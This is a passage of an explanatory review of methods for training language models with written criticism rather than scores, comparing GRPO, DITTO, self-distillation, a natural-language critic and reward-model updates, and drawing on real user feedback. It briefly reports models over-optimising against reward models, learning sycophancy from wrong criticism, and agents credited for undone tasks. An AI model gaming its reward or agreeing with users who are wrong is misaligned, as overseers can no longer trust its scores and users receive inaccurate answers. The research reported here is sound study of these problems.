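| MATH500 (competition maths) | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
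| LitBench (stories, scored 1 to 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

Seeing criticism was enough to improve the model's first answers on Binary Matrix, but not on the other two puzzles. Both new methods did far better on the puzzles and somewhat better in maths. Part of the gain may come from the larger model's knowledge reaching the smaller one through the criticism, since GRPO had no such source. Training on revisions did worse when Song and colleagues replaced the criticism with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct.

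*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to tasks where a correct answer is harder to define. Its 8-billion-parameter model, DITTO, had to imitate people in ten ways, such as playing a character from a novel, negotiating, and giving the wrong answer a confused pupil would give. A judge, usually the small model GPT-5-nano, scored each draft and criticised it on several dimensions. DITTO then wrote a second draft, and GRPO compared first and second drafts in one group.

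The average score over the ten tasks was 0.533 before training, 0.678 after GRPO and 0.726 after DITTO. DITTO gained most on tasks such as matching a person's writing style (0.61 against 0.47 for GRPO) and choosing what a character would do (0.80 against 0.69). GRPO did better at role play and at imitating pupils' mistakes. Sun and colleagues tested about 100 examples per task, so a difference of a few hundredths on one task could be due to chance.

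On the negotiation task, GRPO made the agent worse at keeping its private information secret, while DITTO largely preserved this ability. GRPO trains on a single score that combines several dimensions, so a gain on one can hide a loss on another, whereas written criticism can directly identify a leak of private information.

The criticism also changed as the model improved. In one negotiation, the agent had to sell something for at least $17.30. Early in training, the judge criticized its dismissive language and its failure to steer the buyer towards a deal. A hundred steps later, it criticized over-complicated bonus schemes. Such policy-dependent feedback is a problem for an agent that adds up labels over a whole session, but less of a problem for DITTO, because it uses each criticism immediately, on the draft it was about.

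Sun and colleagues say that DITTO beat GPT-5-nano on every task, and conclude that DITTO was learning from the criticism rather than copying a stronger model. But their results show that GPT-5-nano did better on one task, imitating pupils' mistakes, where it scored 0.58 and DITTO 0.56. GPT-5-nano also judged the outputs on most tasks that needed a judge, so some of DITTO's gain may reflect GPT-5-nano's biases as a judge.

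### Matching a copy of the model that has seen the criticism

A second approach keeps the model's original answer and identifies the words in it that the criticism would have changed. In self-distillation, a copy of the model receives the question and the criticism, while the model receives only the question. Training moves the model's word probabilities towards the copy's.

A chatbot averaging twelve numbers might correctly add them up to 96 but then divide by 10. After writing "96 /", it might give "10" a probability of 80% and "12" a probability of 20%. A copy of the model that is also given the feedback "There are twelve numbers, so divide by 12" might give them 5% and 95%. Training the model to match the copy therefore makes "12" much more likely at that point. The model and the copy roughly agree on the earlier words, so training leaves those mostly unchanged. A score of zero would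 have made the whole answer less likely, including the correct sum.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues tested this idea on programming in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), where the feedback includes error messages from running the code. They found that error messages and sample solutions each added information the other lacked. The weakest model they tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, did significantly better when they combined self-distillation with GRPO, while stronger models did slightly better with self-distillation alone. The reason may be that a weak model can't always work out what a criticism implies, and the copy is no more capable than the model it teaches.

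Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared different kinds of information to show the copy. In one approach, a separate, fixed model criticised the learner's reasoning step by step. Training with this criticism beat GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward by 16.11 percentage points, averaged over 12 attempts per question, and beat showing the copy a reference solution by 5.27 points. If a reference solution takes a different approach from the learner's, the copy will also disagree with steps that were fine. The step-by-step criticism mainly changed the words where the reasoning failed.

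The method's scores collapsed on most measures in Sun and colleagues' negotiation task, other than keeping secrets. Combining it with GRPO helped, but DITTO still did better. Criticism of a negotiation rarely points to one wrong word, and the copy's probabilities do not show whether its advice would lead to a better deal.

### A critic that writes its judgement in words

Both routes so far rely on criticism of a finished answer. An agent that books flights or handles returns takes many actions before anyone knows whether it succeeded. The usual remedy is an actor-critic algorithm, whose critic rates each step with a number. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a critic that gives written feedback instead, using one language model for every role.

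1. Given the conversation so far and a proposed action, the critic writes a short prediction of how the rest will go and whether it will succeed.
2. Once the agent has acted, the critic predicts again from the new situation. The model merges what happened with the new prediction into one description, and training makes the critic more likely to write that description in the first place.
3. The critic uses its predictions to write a judgement of the action and the reasons for it.
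4. The model rewrites the action in light of that judgement, and training makes it more likely to take the rewritten action unprompted.

The second step works like Q-learning but uses text instead of numbers, so a likely failure late in a conversation gradually affects the predictions for earlier steps.

The table compares the method with GRPO and PPO, two reinforcement learning algorithms that use only scores, and with a version of self-distillation that shows the copy four other attempts instead of a critique. Each figure is the percentage of tasks the model completed.

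| Learner | Method | Maths | 20 Questions | Customer service, shop | Customer service, airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | PPO | 52.3 | 17.2 | 31 | 14 |
| | GRPO | 52.5 | 18.4 | 32 | 11 |
| | Self-distillation | 57.1 | 10.4 | 24 | 14 |
| | Written critic | 56.2 | 26.0 | 42 | 22 |
| QwQ 32B | PPO | 73.4 | 24.0 | 52 | 41 |
| | GRPO | 71.8 | 25.6 | 49 | 39 |
| | Self-distillation | 70.1 | 26.8 | 35 | 29 |
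| | Written critic | 72.7 | 32.1 | 56 | 43 |

The written critic helped most in tasks with several steps. Hong and colleagues report a 30% improvement over standard reinforcement learning in the guessing game and the shop. That holds for the smaller model, but the larger one leads PPO in the shop by only 4 points out of 52, or about 8%. A model that already reasons well may gain less from a critic with the same abilities. The method lost its advantage in maths, where the model takes a single action and the critic can predict only whether the answer is right.

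The written critic also predicted success less accurately than a numerical one, though it was more useful for improving the agent. Hong and colleagues had another language model turn the critic's judgements into probabilities of success. These explained 33% of the variation in results in the shop, up from 18% before training, while a critic that learned to output a number explained 41%. When they used the written judgements only to pick the best of several proposed actions, success in the shop fell from 42% to 29% with the smaller model and from 56% to 51% with the larger one. Most of the benefit therefore came from using the critic's reasons to rewrite the action.

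The mathematical guarantee depends on turning the words back into numbers. It assumes that the judgements can be ranked from worst to best, for instance by how positive they are, and that this ranking matches the order of the true action values. Circular judgements would violate the first assumption, just as a reward model cannot represent circular preferences.

### Using criticism to update a reward model

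The fourth route keeps the reward model and uses criticism to correct it. As the language model trains, it learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates, so the predicted score keeps rising while the real quality falls. This known problem is called over-optimisation.

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) return to the expert during training. The language model trains against the reward model for a while, an expert criticises a sample of its latest answers, the reward model learns from the criticism, and training resumes. This is meant to save the time of experts who can judge good work but can't read 100,000 examples of it. In the experiments, Claude Opus models acted as the expert, Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan experiments in AI safety research. Each learner also supplied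 its own reward model.

Ye and Benton first trained each learner directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 judgements, then measured how much of the resulting improvement they could recover with methods that needed fewer judgements. Their baseline trained the learner against an untrained reward model and used the expert only to check when to stop. It recovered 8% of the improvement for stories and 39% for research plans. Adding a written marking guide based on the expert's criticism recovered about 35% in both cases, which was no better than the baseline for the stronger learner, the one writing research plans. Training the reward model on the expert's full written judgements recovered about 80% for stories with up to 20 times fewer judgements than direct training, and all of the improvement with 3 times fewer. For research plans, it recovered all of the improvement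 with 10 times fewer.

In the story task, training a reward model on the expert's scores alone, with as much data as the largest written version, led to over-optimisation within 200 training steps in every round. The written version was much more robust. A reward model trained on the criticism without the scores recovered about 80% of the improvement, the same as one trained on both, with a fraction of the data.

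This is the most direct evidence that written criticism conveys something a score leaves out, but the two models also differed in how they grade. The scores-only model outputs a number immediately, while the other learned to write out its reasoning first. The second model may be harder to fool because it reasons at length, and the expert's words may simply be a good way to teach that habit. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. The expert's repeated scores for the same story typically varied by only 4 or 5 points out of 100, and a tired human expert might be less consistent.

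### Remarks from real users

In all of these recent experiments the feedback came from models or programs, although chatbot users criticise answers every day. Their criticisms appear in two public collections of conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a site where people compare chatbots, and WildChat comes from a service that gave users free access to GPT models in exchange for their conversation logs.

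Estimates of how much feedback users' follow-up messages contain differ widely. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in the user's second message in 30 of them. For *WildReward* (2026), a reward model that learns from such feedback, a language model classified follow-up messages from the same collection and labelled 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap, since Liu and colleagues count a rephrased request or a request for missing detail as negative feedback.

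On either definition, praise is rare. People who trained Sophie, the simulated robot, sent mostly positive messages, but people who want an answer from a chatbot complain or move on. Praise also doesn't always mean the answer was good. Liu and colleagues found that requests leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average in both collections. Users often praised a chatbot for complying with a request it should have refused. *WildReward* describes users who complain about correct refusals.

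Finding feedback in conversations also introduces errors. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label whole conversations, about four in ten of the messages it marked as feedback were not feedback, and it missed almost two thirds of the actual feedback messages.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of users' complaints helps in training. For 20,000 conversations in which a user had complained, GPT-4o-mini wrote a better answer, either from the original question alone or from the question and the complaint. They trained two older 7-billion-parameter models on the results. Using the complaints raised scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, in three of four comparisons and made no difference in the fourth. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, it lowered scores in all four, in the worst case from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning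 to guess what users left unsaid may make a model worse at following clear instructions.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute the conclusion that such remarks are too noisy to use. They asked a model to improve an answer with and without the user's remark, and had a second model judge whether each new answer fixed the problem. Across 1,000 real remarks, including the remark raised the share of new answers that fixed the problem from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B. Yet a judge comparing the two new answers often preferred the one written without the remark. When only the answer written with the remark fixed the problem, the judge chose that answer 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen.

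So an automatic judge can hide the value of feedback. Liu and colleagues' own data partly fit this. Given only the original question, their reward model preferred answers that used the complaint 19% of the time. When it was also given the complaint, it preferred them 48% of the time.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues' measure of whether a problem was fixed barely agreed with a human annotator on real remarks (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Agreement was good, at 0.81, on a separate set of answers into which they had inserted errors. On that set, simulated remarks raised the share of fixed answers from 86% to 96% for Gemini and from 43% to 78% for Qwen. But those remarks were written to describe the inserted errors correctly, so the test doesn't show what happens when the user is wrong. They improved individual answers but did not train a model on the results.

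Don-Yehiya and colleagues' most useful finding for training may be that many remarks concern only the person who made them. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the complaint is reasonable, but a model that learns from it will offer vegan recipes to everybody. The researchers had a model judge whether each remark should apply to all users who ask the same question, and it decided that 47.9% should. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its decisions.

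This may explain part of the disappointing WildBench result. The other half of the remarks could also be used to adapt answers to the person who made them. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a method that combines remarks with a user's longer conversation history, and reports clear improvements when success is measured for each user.

### Wrong, polite and vague criticism

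Written feedback can be wrong, and a model may learn to follow it anyway. Tayal and colleagues list this as a risk of training on full critiques. The main experiments of Song, Sun, Hong and Ye and their colleagues don't test it directly, because none deliberately introduced false criticism or contradictory critics. *UniSD* (2026) comes closer by giving the copy in self-distillation a wrong answer to imitate in 5 to 20% of training examples, though these were false demonstrations rather than false criticism.

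The methods differ in how well they guard against a critic's mistakes. Suppose a model answers a maths question correctly 60% of the time, and a critic wrongly objects to a correct answer. If the model changes it to a wrong one, the independent check in Song and colleagues' method gives the revision a reward of 0, and so a weight of −0.6, and training makes that revision less likely. In DITTO, the judge that wrote the criticism also scores the revision, so it may well reward the model for following mistaken criticism. Self-distillation without a reward trains the model directly on the copy's changed probabilities, with no check on whether the criticism was right.

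Criticism can also teach a model sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Tayal and colleagues note that even well-meant feedback has this effect when it is incorrect. Training does not always correct this. Song and colleagues normally end an exchange as soon as the answer is fully correct, so in tasks with a right answer the model is criticized only after a real mistake and gets no practice in defending a correct answer.

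People can mislead a model by being polite. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, followed small language models that worked by day and trained each night on the day's successes. In most tests, a model with 0.6 billion parameters bought products in a simulated online shop. When it trained on purchases that had really succeeded, its score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When it judged its own work instead, it improved at first and then got worse.

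Kongsilp then had a separate model infer success from what simulated shoppers said. One version took "thank you so much for trying" as approval, and three of the five learners it taught collapsed after the first night. Each had learned from one to three failures mislabeled as successes. A later version first checked whether the shopper had given a clear verdict. Four of its five learners scored 53 to 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 scored by learners given the true results. By day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22, although almost all their lessons were correct. They received only about two lessons a day, and Kongsilp does not determine what caused the decline.

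In a customer-service test, simulated customers thanked the agent for tasks it hadn't done, because they couldn't see the database. The model that interpreted their remarks understood them correctly, yet the agent had failed in 80% of the conversations the model chose for training. The consistency C would not reveal this problem, because these customers said what they believed and could have had a C of 1, so the agent also needs to know what the customer could check.

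Vague criticism does less damage but teaches little. An error message often shows that an attempt failed without showing which decision caused the failure. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a setting where self-distillation from such messages made a model worse. It proposes having the copy of the model first work out which step led to the failure, then using that explanation in training.

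Designers who replace scores with written feedback also lose a simple way to see whether training is working, because they can't plot critiques after every step as they can an average reward. In their version with marking guides, Ye and Benton used most of their expert judgements to choose between reward models and check for over-optimisation. Hong and colleagues needed another language model to turn critiques into numbers before they could evaluate their critic. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that such a model can be a poor judge of progress. Tayal and colleagues add that the field has no formal guarantees about when written feedback improves learning.

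### Where a score is enough

A program can check a proof, a sum or a piece of code millions of times with almost no computation, and it gives the same verdict every time. For such tasks, a plain score is hard to improve on if the model already succeeds fairly often. PPO had the best maths result with Hong and colleagues' larger model, at 73.4% against 72.7% for the written critic. Song and colleagues' methods improved on GRPO by only 2 to 8 points on MATH500, and needed a 235-billion-parameter critic during training.

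The logic puzzles also have checkable answers, and criticism more than doubled the success rate on Knights and Knaves. The model had started at 5.8%, compared with 37.6% in maths, so scores alone gave it little to learn from. Written criticism therefore seems most useful when success is rare or when no program can detect it.

The recent methods still use numerical scores alongside written criticism. Song and colleagues use the reward to decide which revisions to learn from, and Sun and colleagues use the judge's scores in the same way. Hong and colleagues' critic predicts the final reward, and Ye and Benton's language model maximises a predicted score. The criticism helps the model find a better answer, and the score is used to check whether it has. A system that learns only from users' remarks has no such check, so Kongsilp recommends mixing in verified results wherever they exist.
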